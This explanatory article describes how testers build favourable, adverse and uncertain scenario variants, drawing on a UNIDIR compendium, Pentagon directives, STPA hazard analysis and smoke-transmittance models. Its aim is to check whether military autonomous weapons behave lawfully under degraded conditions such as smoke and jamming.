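# Building favourable, adverse and uncertain scenario variants to test military autonomous systems

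## What scenario variants are and who uses them

Scenario variants are versions of one military situation that have the same place, forces and mission and differ only in conditions such as the weather, the quality of the intelligence, the amount of jamming or the number of civilians nearby. Armed forces, engineers and lawyers use them to examine autonomous systems, which are machines that carry out parts of a mission without a person directing each step. In some cases, those parts include choosing a target and attacking it.

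Suppose an armed system is monitoring a street while infantry advance along it. In clear air, its cameras clearly show a man holding a rifle at a third-floor window, and the software correctly classifies him as a combatant. An hour later, smoke from a nearby strike drifts into the street. The man is still at the window, but the cameras now show only a dark upright shape with something long beside it that could be a rifle or a broom. Testers need to run the scenario both with and without smoke, keeping everything else the same. If they ran only the clear-air version, they would record a pass without knowing how the system behaves in smoke. If they ran only the smoky version and the software misclassified the shape, they could not tell whether the smoke caused the error or whether the software confuses rifles with brooms in clear air too.

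The correct action may also differ between the two runs. It may be right to engage in clear air but to hold fire and ask a supervisor in smoke. A system that does the same thing both times could therefore fail one of the tests. Testers have to write down the *expected behaviour* for each run beforehand, or they will be tempted to accept whatever the system does.

The *system under test* is the software, the sensors and the people who supervise them. The *baseline* is the part of the scenario that testers keep fixed, which here is the street, the two forces, the mission and the man at the window. An *operational variable* is a feature that testers change, such as visibility. Testers set each variable to a *condition*, which can be favourable (the best case in that context), adverse (the worst case) or uncertain (unknown, or changing as the mission runs). A *variant* is the baseline with one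 condition chosen for every variable, so clear air with heavy jamming and clear air with no jamming are two variants. *Ground truth* is what is actually the case, whether or not the system can detect it. For example, the man has a rifle whether or not there is smoke.

### The UNIDIR compendium

The scheme of favourable, adverse and uncertain conditions comes from *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published in June 2026. Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The compendium calls each of the three settings of a single variable a "variant". Testers need that word for the complete scenario, so "condition" is the safer name for one setting.

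UNIDIR is a voluntarily funded, autonomous research institute within the UN; nine governments and Microsoft supported this project. The project grew out of more than ten years of discussion about autonomous weapons among states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particular kinds of arms. These states agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons but disagree over how it applies and whether it needs new rules. A UNIDIR study in 2024 and 2025 found that many of these disagreements came from existing differences in how governments interpret the law, which autonomy made larger. The same study found that working through scenarios together helped people from government, industry and universities arrive at concrete measures. The compendium is the result of UNIDIR's subsequent consultations with more than twenty military, technical, legal and academic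 experts between September 2025 and January 2026.

According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the treaty's review conference in November 2026 failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide its legal force later.

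Of the 43 scenarios, 29 belong to an invented war between two states, Alpha and Beta, with ten on land, eleven at sea and eight in the air. In the other 14, Alpha fights an organised armed group. Each scenario has a narrative, a mission with its targets, several ways an autonomous weapon might take part, a table of operational variables and a list of legal questions.

The smoky street resembles the first land scenario, in which Alpha's advance on a city has slowed in front of three apartment buildings. Alpha's commanders believe the buildings hold a Beta command post, two reinforced infantry platoons and an anti-armour team. Civilians are still moving about irregularly, despite earlier guidance to leave, and smoke from a strike to the west obscures the eastern façades. Alpha could use an autonomous weapon to attack the command post, suppress hostile fire or watch over its own infantry as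 they move. Persi Paoli and colleagues list degraded sensors and friendly fire among the risks of using the weapon to watch over infantry.

The scenarios do not specify particular weapons. Users add their own systems, doctrine and rules of engagement (the orders governing when troops may use force), and record what they have added. Governments can then compare their reasoning about the same scenario without revealing what their weapons can do. The scenarios are therefore deliberately incomplete, and need a good deal of further work before anyone can run them as engineering tests.

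Persi Paoli and colleagues do not endorse autonomous weapons, recommend acquiring them or offer legal conclusions in the compendium. They include an autonomous weapon in each scenario only as a possible means, without assuming that it is necessary, feasible or lawful there. The compendium is therefore not proof that UNIDIR considers a given use acceptable.

### The legal rules that the variants put under strain

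International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. A few of its rules matter for almost every variant.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. Medical and religious personnel are also protected, as is anyone *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, capture or wounds). This last group is hard for software to handle because a person can stop being a lawful target between two frames of video.

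Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Applying the rule requires judgement because it sets no numerical threshold and compares forecasts of two different things.

The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be protected or the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. Lawyers judge an attack by the information reasonably available at the time to the people who decided on it, including information they could have found but did not.

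These duties still apply in full when smoke fills the street, but the smoke changes how much verification is practicable. If too little is practicable to remove the doubt, the presumption of civilian status points towards holding fire. In a conflict with an armed group, the treaty rules are less extensive, though the same core duties bind the parties as customary law. Fighters without uniforms are also harder to tell from the people around them. For the apartment buildings, Persi Paoli and colleagues ask two questions that do not arise in a clear-air scenario: how the weapon would detect that its surroundings had degraded its performance, and what its makers had programmed it to do then.

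### Discussing a variant and measuring a system

People use variants for two quite different jobs, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

UNIDIR wrote the compendium for structured discussion. Suppose a lawyer, an infantry officer and an engineer work through the street in clear air and agree that the weapon may engage the man at the window. The facilitator then adds the smoke. The lawyer objects that nobody can now verify the target. The engineer thinks a thermal camera would help a little, and the officer wants a person to confirm each shot. They might end up with a requirement that when image quality falls below a stated level, the weapon must hold fire until its supervisor confirms the target. Such a discussion can also expose a gap in doctrine or a disagreement that the participants had not noticed, and it can turn a general principle into something an engineer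 can build. Persi Paoli and colleagues write that participants can start with an existing system and work out how it could lawfully be used, or start with an intended use and work out the sensing accuracy, override functions and communications that a system would need.

The group has not found out whether any actual weapon meets the requirement. If the participants end a workshop agreeing that the weapon "would hold fire", they have established what they want it to do.

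A test organisation has to run a weapon to learn what it does. In an invented example, a system makes two misidentifications in 200 trials in clear air and eighteen in 200 trials in smoke. The error rate rises from 1 to 9 per cent, and if nothing else changed, the smoke is the likely cause. This finding applies only to the software version and kind of smoke tested. Testers also cannot tell from the figures whether 9 per cent is tolerable, because that depends on who is in the street, what a mistake would do to them and whether a supervisor would catch it in time.

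Testers need the discussion to know what counts as correct behaviour in smoke, and lawyers and commanders need the measurements so that they do not have to argue from the manufacturer's description. Some questions can only be answered with both. For example, Persi Paoli and colleagues ask of every scenario whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect. Answering this requires agreement on what compliance means in that street, and then results for both weapons under the same conditions. An error rate for the autonomous weapon alone is not enough, because soldiers also make mistakes in smoke.

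### Wargames, simulations and trials

In a *wargame*, people make decisions for opposing sides and deal with the consequences. An umpire might announce the smoke and see whether the officer in charge withdraws the weapon, restricts its use or changes nothing. This is a good way to study human choices under pressure but not the weapon itself, because its performance in the game is an assumption made by the umpire or written into the rulebook.

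A *simulation* is a computer model of the situation, with or without people taking part. Engineers can run the street thousands of times, thickening the smoke a little on each run and moving the man from window to window, at almost no cost. The value of these tests depends on *fidelity*, which is how closely the model reproduces the real system and its surroundings. If the simulated smoke only dims the picture, while real smoke also drifts, glows and hides half a body, the software may pass a test that doesn't match conditions on the real street.

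*Live trials* put the actual system on a range, with smoke generators and with dummies or volunteers in the windows, so the optics and the smoke are real. But testers can do only a few runs, cannot reproduce the same wind each time, and cannot put people at risk to find out whether the weapon would avoid harming them. Test organisations therefore combine methods in *live, virtual and constructive testing*, which joins real equipment, people in simulators and wholly simulated forces in one event. For example, a real vehicle on the range may face an enemy platoon that exists only as data fed to its sensors.

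Tests also differ in their purpose and in when they take place in a system's life. *Developmental testing* happens while engineers can still change the design. It is meant to find faults and the conditions under which performance fails, so a failed run can be very useful. *Operational testing* comes later and assesses whether ordinary units, with their actual training and support, can carry out their mission with the system in realistic conditions. The smoke variant is useful in both: a developmental tester uses it to find the smoke density at which identification fails, and an operational tester uses it to see whether a tired supervisor with three other screens to watch notices the failure.

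### What the Pentagon asks of its testers

The United States has the most detailed public rules on the subject. The main one is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software, and for enough realistic developmental and operational testing to give confidence that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic surroundings and against adaptive adversaries who take countermeasures. The weapon must also stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off or seek further input from its operator. Because adversaries adapt, testers cannot treat adverse conditions as random. An enemy who learns that the system holds fire in smoke, for example, will start burning tyres. *Weapons autonomy*, a Federation of American Scientists note on the original 2012 version, quotes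 a list of causes of failure that includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. The 2023 version also requires a new review by senior officials when a weapon's intended environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved, so an approval covers a range of conditions as well as the weapon itself.

That text may soon be replaced. In a March primer, the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing about what the update should contain in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unconfirmed whether the department has since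 issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the safest one to work from. A defence bill described in June 2026 in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons.

The memorandum also defines reliability as the ability to perform without failure under given conditions, and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. Testers can measure reliability by running one scenario repeatedly, but they need a set of variants to measure robustness.

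The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) gives non-binding advice on method, mainly for the independent government teams that test systems during development. Manual 5000.101 covers operational testing. The guidebook starts from the fact that no human operator is in continuous control. Testers of a crewed vehicle can rely on the driver for much of the response to a strange situation, but an autonomous vehicle has to observe, orient, decide and act by itself in whatever conditions it meets. Responsibility for safety also shifts from the user towards the people who designed, built and tested the vehicle.

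Variants directly address several of the difficulties in the guidebook. Requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, inconsistent or impossible to test, and writing down the expected behaviour for the smoky street partly solves this. When testers cannot inspect the inner workings of software, they do not know how it will perform in untried scenarios. Variants reduce this uncertainty but do not eliminate it. The available methods include adversarial testing, in which testers play the enemy, and searches for the boundary at which performance fails.

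The guidebook covers systems that act physically in the world and leaves out decision aids that do not, but that boundary may change. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software which selects targets and directs drones should count as an autonomous weapon, because the decision to strike is increasingly made there rather than in the munition. If the revised directive adopts this view, testers will need variants set in the command post as well as on the street, and the adverse condition may be two sensor feeds that show the man with the rifle in different places.

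## Fixing the baseline and writing the three conditions

Testers turn a scenario into a test in six steps. They first state the question the test must answer. They then write the mission, targets and limits of authority, and freeze the baseline. Next, they choose the variables and write three conditions for each. Finally, they write the expected behaviour for each variant. The order matters. For example, testers who choose variables before settling the question tend to choose whatever is easy to set up.

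### The question, and two places to start

A test question must name a behaviour, the circumstances and a measure. For example, when smoke makes an armed man and an unarmed man look alike at 100 metres, does the weapon hold fire and alert its supervisor within five seconds? "Does the weapon work in smoke?" is too vague to test. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing similarly says that requirements should define which decisions the system must make, what information it needs to make them, how to tell a good decision from a bad one, and the range of operating conditions. It also warns that a test produces little useful evidence if the system is certain to fail it or certain to pass it easily.

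The question depends on whether the team begins with a known system or an intended use, the two starting points Persi Paoli and colleagues describe.

Suppose the team already has a gun mounted on a small tracked vehicle, with a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a radio link to a supervisor. The team asks which of the roles the vehicle can fill would be lawful in the street with the apartment buildings. The answer is a set of restrictions, such as "use it to watch over infantry, and only when visibility exceeds 80 metres".

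A team that starts from an intended use, such as watching over infantry in streets like this one, has no particular product in mind. It lists every way an autonomous weapon might do the job and leaves feasibility and legality for the analysis to settle. It then works backwards from the conditions to what the weapon must be able to do. If gunmen appear at windows 100 metres away for two seconds at a time, the sensors must recognise a rifle within two seconds at that range. If the building next door is full of residents, the weapon's geographical limits must be precise enough to separate one façade from the next. The result is a specification that takes many of its numbers from the conditions.

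Teams that start from an existing product tend to write conditions it can handle, while teams that start without one can write a specification that nobody can build. Persi Paoli and colleagues allow a team to combine the two approaches in one exercise. A sensible way is to derive the requirements before anyone reads the manufacturer's data sheet, and then test the real system against them.

### Mission, targets and limits of authority

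The compendium includes a template for writing further scenarios. The narrative stops when force is imminent, without specifying a weapon or outcome. The mission description is one sentence long. The targets must be specific, such as "the command post in these buildings" rather than "enemy headquarters".

In Land-101, the scenario with the three apartment buildings, Alpha's mission is to neutralise the Beta command post and troops inside so that other forces can move through the district. Alpha's troops may engage only combatants and military objectives that they have positively identified, and they are not cleared for area-wide strikes.

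That is enough for a discussion, but an engineer needs "positively identified" to be a rule that software can apply, such as agreement between two independent sensors. The compendium's background to the land war mentions national rules on confirming targets from several sources, thresholds for autonomous engagement, and aborting when electronic warfare interferes, but users have to supply the values.

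The weapon's authority to fire also needs limits. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The 2012 version required only a time limit on engagements, while the 2023 version adds a geographical limit and allows other environmental and operational ones. In the street scenario, the weapon might be limited to these three façades and the next forty minutes, with no firing when visibility is below 50 metres. The smoke variants can then test whether the weapon obeys the visibility limit.

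### Freezing the baseline

Persi Paoli and colleagues let users change anything in a scenario, including the forces and the mission, as long as they label the change. The facilitator records each change so that nobody later attributes a conclusion from an altered scenario to the original.

Testers freeze the baseline and give it a version number so that they can trace a difference in results to a difference in conditions. If somebody later widens the street or adds a platoon, the scenario becomes a new baseline, and the team does not pool results from the two versions.

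The Land-101 scenario doesn't give the time of day, street width, distances or number of residents. A simulation can't run without these, and a thermal camera may perform quite differently at noon and at midnight. The team fills in the missing details before freezing the scenario and marks each one as its own addition.

Each fact should then appear in only one place, either fixed in the baseline or varied as a condition. Land-101 breaks this rule, although Persi Paoli and colleagues intend the variables not to change the narrative's core facts. The narrative has smoke drifting through the district and civilians moving irregularly, while the favourable conditions have almost no smoke and predictable civilian movement. A team that wants to run the favourable variant must first remove the smoke and the civilians' movements from the narrative and keep them only in the table of variables.

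Testers also have reason to start from a scenario that somebody else wrote. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing, requires an independent set of test data that the system's developers never see. The data must use pre-existing scenarios, such as those from defence planning, and allow for erroneous inputs. A scenario that predates the test is harder to tailor to the system's strengths, and developers who have not seen the data cannot tune the software to it.

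### Choosing the variables

Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend that every scenario include one variable for the reliability of the intelligence and one that clearly affects the risk to civilians. These two bear on most of the legal questions, because the first affects whether an attacker can verify the target and the second affects who would suffer from a mistake. Users then add any other variables they need.

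The list of causes of failure that FAS quotes from the 2012 directive is one source of ideas. It includes jamming, decoys, human error, breakdowns between people and machines, malfunctions and degraded communications. Land-101 doesn't cover the whole list, since none of its seven variables concerns the supervisor.

Another source is a structured survey of experts. Pincombe's *Scenarios for Trusted Autonomous Systems* describes how Australia's defence science organisation used one to find the variables that would matter most in future land warfare. It consulted 93 military experts from all corps of the army, as well as 25 staff college students. In this kind of survey, each expert answers alone and anonymously, which should make it easier for a captain to disagree with a general. The organisers summarise the answers, send back revised questions and repeat the process, usually at least three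 times, until the answers converge. The early rounds collect ideas in words, and the later ones produce numbers.

Pincombe acknowledges that the method's weakness is that experts name variables that have mattered in the past. His example is HMS *Glorious*, a British aircraft carrier that German battleships sank off Norway on 8 June 1940. The ship had no aircraft on patrol and no lookout in the crow's nest, and the British had ignored an analysis of radio traffic that pointed to a German squadron at sea. Pincombe argues that the biggest problem is likely to be a critical variable that nobody has identified. More runs will not fix this, because every run will omit that variable.

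### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard-analysis method for finding variables by reasoning about the system instead of relying on memory. Its standard manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). STPA treats safety as a control problem, because an accident can happen even when every component works as designed if some part of the system issues the wrong command for the circumstances.

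The analysis has four steps. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. It draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. It lists the control actions that would be unsafe, and then works out how each of them could come about. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give it when the situation calls for it.
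- The controller gives it when it creates a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft. The lander's legs vibrate as they deploy, and the sensors wrongly register a touchdown. Following its instructions, the computer disables the thruster while the craft is still in the air, and the lander crashes.

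In the street example, the loss is the death of a civilian, and the hazard is that the weapon fires at somebody who is not a lawful target. The software commands the gun, the supervisor can order it to hold fire, and the cameras and radio link carry information back. For the action "open fire", the weapon would behave unsafely if it withheld fire while the anti-armour team aimed at Alpha's infantry, fired at a resident, fired before the supervisor's confirmation arrived, or kept firing after a gunman had fallen wounded.

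The system could fire at a resident after mistaking them for the gunman. Smoke hides the window for four seconds, and the software keeps its record of the gunman open, as its designers intended for short interruptions. Meanwhile, the gunman runs upstairs and a resident comes to the window. When the smoke thins, a human shape reappears in the same place, and the software treats it as the same man. The supervisor might have stopped the shot, but was watching another screen.

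This gives the testers several things to vary. They need smoke that comes in gusts, because steady smoke would never produce this error, as well as defenders who move and residents on the middle floors. They also need to vary the number of other screens the supervisor has to watch, which Land-101 does not include.

JASA (2025), a Japanese association for embedded-systems technology, advises analysts listing unsafe actions to leave objections such as "no resident would go to a window during a firefight" until the fourth step, when they consider whether an action could really occur. They may drop an obviously impossible action if they write down why. Working through the list mechanically makes analysts less likely to miss something because of a hunch. The fourth step is less mechanical, and Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure for it, partly so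 that reviewers can find gaps.

In one encouraging case reported in the guidebook, Bowers and Thomas describe a team that applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before the flight tests. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the software and the human, and made 49 changes to the test procedures. This is a single case, and it does not establish how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident. The guidebook also cautions that the quality of the results depends heavily on the analysts' expertise, and that the method does not itself produce probabilities. A team can use the method to find that gusting smoke matters, but not to estimate how often the smoke will lead to a death.

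### The seven variables of Land-101

The table paraphrases the conditions that Persi Paoli and colleagues give for the apartment buildings.

| Variable | Favourable | Adverse | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence reliability | Several sensors and radio intercepts confirm where the command post is and who holds which floor | Smoke and obstructions hamper surveillance; nobody can place the command post in a particular building | Surveillance reports disagree about which building contains it |
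| Risk to civilians | Troops have confirmation that the lower floors are empty; the few civilians about move predictably | Civilians are on the lower floors and near the entrances during the engagement | Nobody can confirm who is on the middle floors; people move irregularly |
| Urban density and structure | Alpha knows the internal layouts and has a fair idea of the buildings' strength | Multiple storeys and unknown interiors affect munitions and blast | Barricades or internal alterations may change a weapon's effects |
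| Visibility and sensor performance | Clear weather and little smoke allow steady identification of firing positions | Smoke, debris and weather reduce sensor fidelity | Shifting wind may improve the view or make it worse |
| Mobility of the defenders | They stay in place on known floors | They move quickly between floors and buildings | Alpha does not know the routes between the buildings |
| Electronic interference | Beta uses very little | Beta's electronic warfare degrades surveillance feeds and targeting links | Intermittent interference makes targeting data inconsistent |
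| Protected or sensitive sites | No critical civilian infrastructure stands next to the buildings | A clinic and a market are within range of the weapon's effects | It is unclear how many civilians are in neighbouring buildings |

The last column mixes facts that nobody knows with facts that keep changing, and testers have to treat the two differently.

### Four tests of a well-written condition

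A condition should describe a cause in the world, such as smoke, rather than its effect on the system, such as "reduced sensor fidelity". Smoke that blinds a daylight camera may affect a thermal camera much less, so testers who write "reduced sensor fidelity" have assumed part of the result they meant to measure. They also cannot compare two systems in the same smoke. The adverse entries for visibility and electronic interference are flawed because they describe effects. The adverse entry for structure is also flawed, because the number of storeys belongs in the baseline and the rest describes what happens to the munition.

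Testers must be able to *set or observe* the condition. They can put dummies on the lower floors. They can't control the wind on an outdoor range, but they can measure and record it. "Nobody can confirm who is on the middle floors" doesn't meet this requirement as written, because the tester still has to decide who is actually there. The unknown routes between buildings have the same problem, because in any given run the wall either has a hole in it or doesn't.

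A condition must not contradict the baseline or a condition of another variable. The adverse entry for intelligence attributes the bad intelligence to smoke, so a team cannot combine it with the favourable entry for visibility, which has almost no smoke. That combination would be worth running, because good visibility and bad intelligence commonly occur together. Attributing the bad intelligence to an old report instead would remove the contradiction. A clinic also cannot stand beside the buildings in one run and be absent in the next if the place is supposed to stay fixed. The team should put the clinic in the baseline and vary whether it has patients.

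Finally, a condition must *not assume the result* that the test is meant to establish. The favourable entry for visibility has air clear enough to "allow stable identification", but the test should establish whether the system can identify the firing positions. The favourable entry for intelligence has the same fault. Alpha's troops may fire only after positive identification, and an entry that already confirms the command post's location completes a large part of that identification for them. It would be better to provide the video and the intercepts and observe how the system and its supervisor interpret them.

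By these standards, six of the 21 entries pass as they stand: civilians on the lower floors, known internal layouts, shifting wind, defenders who stay put, defenders who move, and very little electronic interference. Even among these, the phrase "during the engagement" is a mistake, because not engaging may be the correct response. The entries on conflicting reports, barricades and intermittent interference pass if the team deletes the half of each that describes an effect. The other twelve need rewriting.

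That is not a complaint about the compendium as an aid to discussion. A lawyer who wants to talk about verification may need only to hear that the sensors are unreliable, and can do without the density of the smoke. An engineer with a smoke generator needs the density. Rewritten for a test, with invented figures, four of the variables might look like this:

| Variable | Favourable | Adverse | Uncertain |
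|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Video and radio intercepts, both ten minutes old, place the command post on the third floor of the middle building | The only report is six hours old and names no particular building | Video points to the middle building, intercepts to the northern one |
| Civilians | None in the buildings; two people on the far pavement | Twelve on the lower floors and four at the entrances | Either none or twelve on the middle floors; the tester decides and tells neither the system nor its supervisor |
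| Visibility | No smoke; an observer can see a man-sized board at 300 metres | Steady smoke; the observer loses the board beyond 40 metres | Gusting smoke; the distance swings between 40 and 200 metres |
| Electronic interference | No jammer | A jammer of a type Beta owns, 400 metres away, transmits on the supervisor's frequency | The same jammer switches on and off at irregular intervals |

### The same variables on a country road

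Conditions do not transfer from one scenario to another, even when the variables have the same names. In Land-102, a Beta supply convoy moves at night through farmland and villages towards the front. It includes two military lorries, two armoured vehicles and an unknown number of commercial vehicles, one of which carries special munitions or parts for air defences, but Alpha does not know which. Civilian cars use the same road. Alpha plans to attack at a canal bridge before the convoy reaches a more populated area.

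In the adverse condition, civilians are on the lower floors in the street scenario, and in cars between the lorries and close to the bridge in the road scenario. The favourable condition is empty floors in the street but light traffic on the road, because nobody can evacuate a public road as they might a building. Cloud and low light replace smoke as the main obstacle to the sensors on the road. Electronic interference degrades feeds and links in the street, but on the road it creates duplicate or inconsistent tracks, so one lorry may appear as two.

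The new variables include how closely military lorries resemble commercial ones and how much time is available. If Alpha waits, the convoy may disperse among more civilians. The street scenario has no variable for time, although Alpha's commander there also worries that delay will help Beta.

The favourable condition should be the best case in context. The convoy on the road sets out in low light, so the favourable condition for visibility is a clear night, not a sunny afternoon. The compendium's adverse entry lists both low light and cloud, but low light belongs in the baseline and only the cloud should vary. The account of the special vehicle is also contradictory and needs fixing. The narrative and the target list both leave the vehicle unidentified, but the favourable condition for intelligence has Alpha identifying it.

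### Setting the limits of the best and worst cases

"Worst case" has no meaning until somebody sets limits for smoke thickness and jamming strength and can defend them.

Adverse weather values can be taken from historical records. Pincombe reports that in Tanunda, a town in South Australia, the average daily maximum in May is 17.5°C and the highest temperature ever recorded in that month is 28.9°C. The Australian record is 50.7°C and the world record is 56.7°C. If the baseline is Tanunda in May, the adverse condition for heat should be about 29°C, because 17.5°C is an ordinary day there and 50.7°C belongs to a different place or season. A buyer who plans to use the vehicle all over Australia needs to test at 50.7°C, but should then write a baseline in which that temperature could occur.

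Threat assessments set the limit for enemy action. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) refers only to "realistic and practicable countermeasures". For Land-101, that means the jammers Beta owns or could plausibly obtain, at a distance where Beta could put them and with the power that their vehicles can supply. Past incidents are a useful check on both sources. Anything that has already happened is possible, even if the assessment rules it out, but a record of incidents won't include tactics an enemy has not yet tried. The guidebook notes, in its advice on generating test scenarios automatically, that setting realistic ranges takes expertise in the subject; a software engineer alone is unlikely to know, for example, how long a burning tyre smokes.

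An adverse case can be too mild. If haze cuts visibility from 300 metres to 200 but all the windows are within 100 metres, the system will probably pass, and its pass in "adverse visibility" will mean very little. An adverse case can also be impossible. Suppose the testers jam every radio frequency in the district at full power. Beta's command post transmits throughout the scenario, which is one reason Alpha thinks it is there, so Beta would be silencing its own headquarters. If the system failed in that run, the failure would be hard to interpret, and the manufacturer would have a good excuse for dismissing the other adverse results.

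A less severe condition may be harder for the software than the most severe one. In thick smoke, which blocks the camera's view, the weapon holds fire, but in thin smoke the camera still picks up a shape, and the software may classify it with more confidence than the image justifies. Testers who run only clear air and the thickest plausible smoke would miss this, so they should also test the densities in between and expect to find problems there.

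### Writing the expected behaviour

The last step before the run is to write down what the system should do in each variant. For the steady smoke, with every other variable favourable and the rifleman at his window, the entry might read: "The weapon holds fire and alerts the supervisor within five seconds that it can no longer identify the target. It keeps watching the window, and fires only if visibility rises above 50 metres and the supervisor confirms the target."

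The expected behaviour has to be written down before the runs because almost any behaviour can look reasonable afterwards. Suppose the weapon fires and hits a rifleman in smoke too thick for it to tell a rifle from a broom. Somebody will say it was right because he was a combatant, but it would also have fired at a resident holding a broom. The expected behaviour must therefore rest on what the system and its supervisor could know at the time, which is also how lawyers judge human attackers. Testers use the ground truth to establish the consequences. Writing the entry early also reveals disagreements. If the lawyer and the infantry officer cannot agree on what the weapon should do in smoke, more runs will not settle the question.

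Holding fire can be a pass because the directive requires a weapon to do so when it cannot stay within its limits. A test that counts only destroyed targets would count holding fire as a failure, and developers would learn to make the weapon less cautious.

Testers also need some variants in which the right action is to shoot, because a weapon with a broken trigger would hold fire in every variant and pass all the smoke runs. They need to check that a weapon which held fire did so for the right reason, which is why the entry for smoke includes the alert to the supervisor. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers should measure how often a system performs its assigned tasks correctly and how often it does things nobody intended. A weapon that never fires would do badly on the first measure, and one that fires at everything on the second.

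Holding fire also carries risks. While the weapon waits in the street, the anti-armour team may destroy one of Alpha's vehicles. On the road, the convoy may reach the villages, where a later attack would endanger more people. Testers should score the behaviour and the mission result separately, so that they can record a run as "correct behaviour, mission failed". If most of the smoke variants end that way, the weapon may be obeying its limits and still be useless for the job. For the convoy, the entry should also name a point on the road beyond which the weapon abandons the attack, because "hold fire and wait" could otherwise lead to an attack in a village.

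Sometimes a run shows that the expected behaviour was wrong. For example, the five-second limit may be too short for any supervisor to read the alert. The team can change the entry, but it should keep the old version and its score, record the reason for the change and run the variant again.

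## Modelling degraded sensors, jamming and lost navigation

The rewritten conditions for the street define steady smoke as smoke in which an observer loses sight of a man-sized board at 40 metres. A range crew can check that with a board and a tape measure, but a simulation needs the fraction of light from a window 100 metres away that still reaches the camera.

### Turning smoke into a number

Smoke absorbs some of the light passing through it and scatters some out of its path. Each metre of uniform smoke removes the same fraction of whatever light is left, so the light decays exponentially with distance:

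*T = e^(−σd)*

*T* is the transmittance (the fraction of light that gets through), *d* is the distance in metres, and σ is the extinction coefficient, which is larger for thicker smoke. If σ is 0.1 per metre, 37 per cent of the light gets through 10 metres of smoke, 14 per cent through 20 metres and less than 2 per cent through 40 metres.

The contrast between a dark object and a bright background fades at the same rate. By convention, people stop seeing the object when the contrast falls to 2 per cent, so the visibility is about 3.9 divided by σ. A visibility of 40 metres means a σ of about 0.1, and 200 metres means about 0.02. The gusting smoke in the uncertain condition varies between these two values. The transmittance to a window 100 metres away then varies between 0.005 and 14 per cent, so a fivefold change in visibility changes the light by a factor of about 3,000.

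The conversion is rough because it assumes a black object against a white background. A grey board with an initial contrast of 0.4 disappears at 30 metres in the same smoke. The contrast threshold also varies. A NATO standard for calculating the range of night-vision devices pairs a σ of 0.4 per kilometre with a visibility of about 7.5 km, which implies a threshold of 5 per cent. At 2 per cent, the same air has a visibility of nearly 10 km, so two teams that both write "visibility 7.5 km" may be using different values of σ. Lee and Shang (2016) argue in *Visibility* that the formula works only where people can see ordinary-sized objects tens of kilometres away, which rules out a smoky street. Testers can avoid the problem by measuring transmittance directly, with a lamp or laser on one side of the smoke and a detector on the other. If 14 per cent of the light crosses 20 metres, σ is about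 0.1 per metre.

A simulation that tracks drifting smoke can also calculate how much signal is lost in the smoke. The Department of Defense's *Quantitative Description of Obscuration Factors for Electro-Optical and Millimeter Wave Systems* (1986) sets out the method. Engineers multiply the concentration of the smoke by the length of the path through it and by a coefficient for that type of smoke and wavelength. From the result they work out the transmittance, the remaining contrast and the probability that somebody recognises the target. Visibility is a poor guide to what a thermal camera can see, because haze affects thermal cameras relatively little, while water in the air affects them more than it affects daylight cameras. The tracked vehicle in the street has one camera of each kind, so its simulation needs two coefficients for the same smoke.

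### From a faded image to a missed target

The usual way to get from image quality to a probability goes back to John Johnson, an American night-vision researcher. In 1958 he asked how many pairs of dark and light bars a viewer would have to be able to tell apart across the width of a target before half of all observers could perform a given task. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give his answers as about 1 pair to detect that something is there, 4 to recognise its class and 6.4 to identify it. Later researchers fitted a curve through the 50 per cent point:

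*P = r^E / (1 + r^E)*, with *E = 2.7 + 0.7r*

Here *r* is the number of pairs the viewer can resolve divided by the number needed for a 50 per cent probability. Suppose the supervisor's video resolves 8 pairs across a man at 100 metres, and a 50 per cent probability of recognition requires 4. Then *r* is 2 and the probability of recognition is 94 per cent. The number of pairs resolved is inversely proportional to distance, so the probability falls to 50 per cent at 200 metres and 11 per cent at 400 metres.

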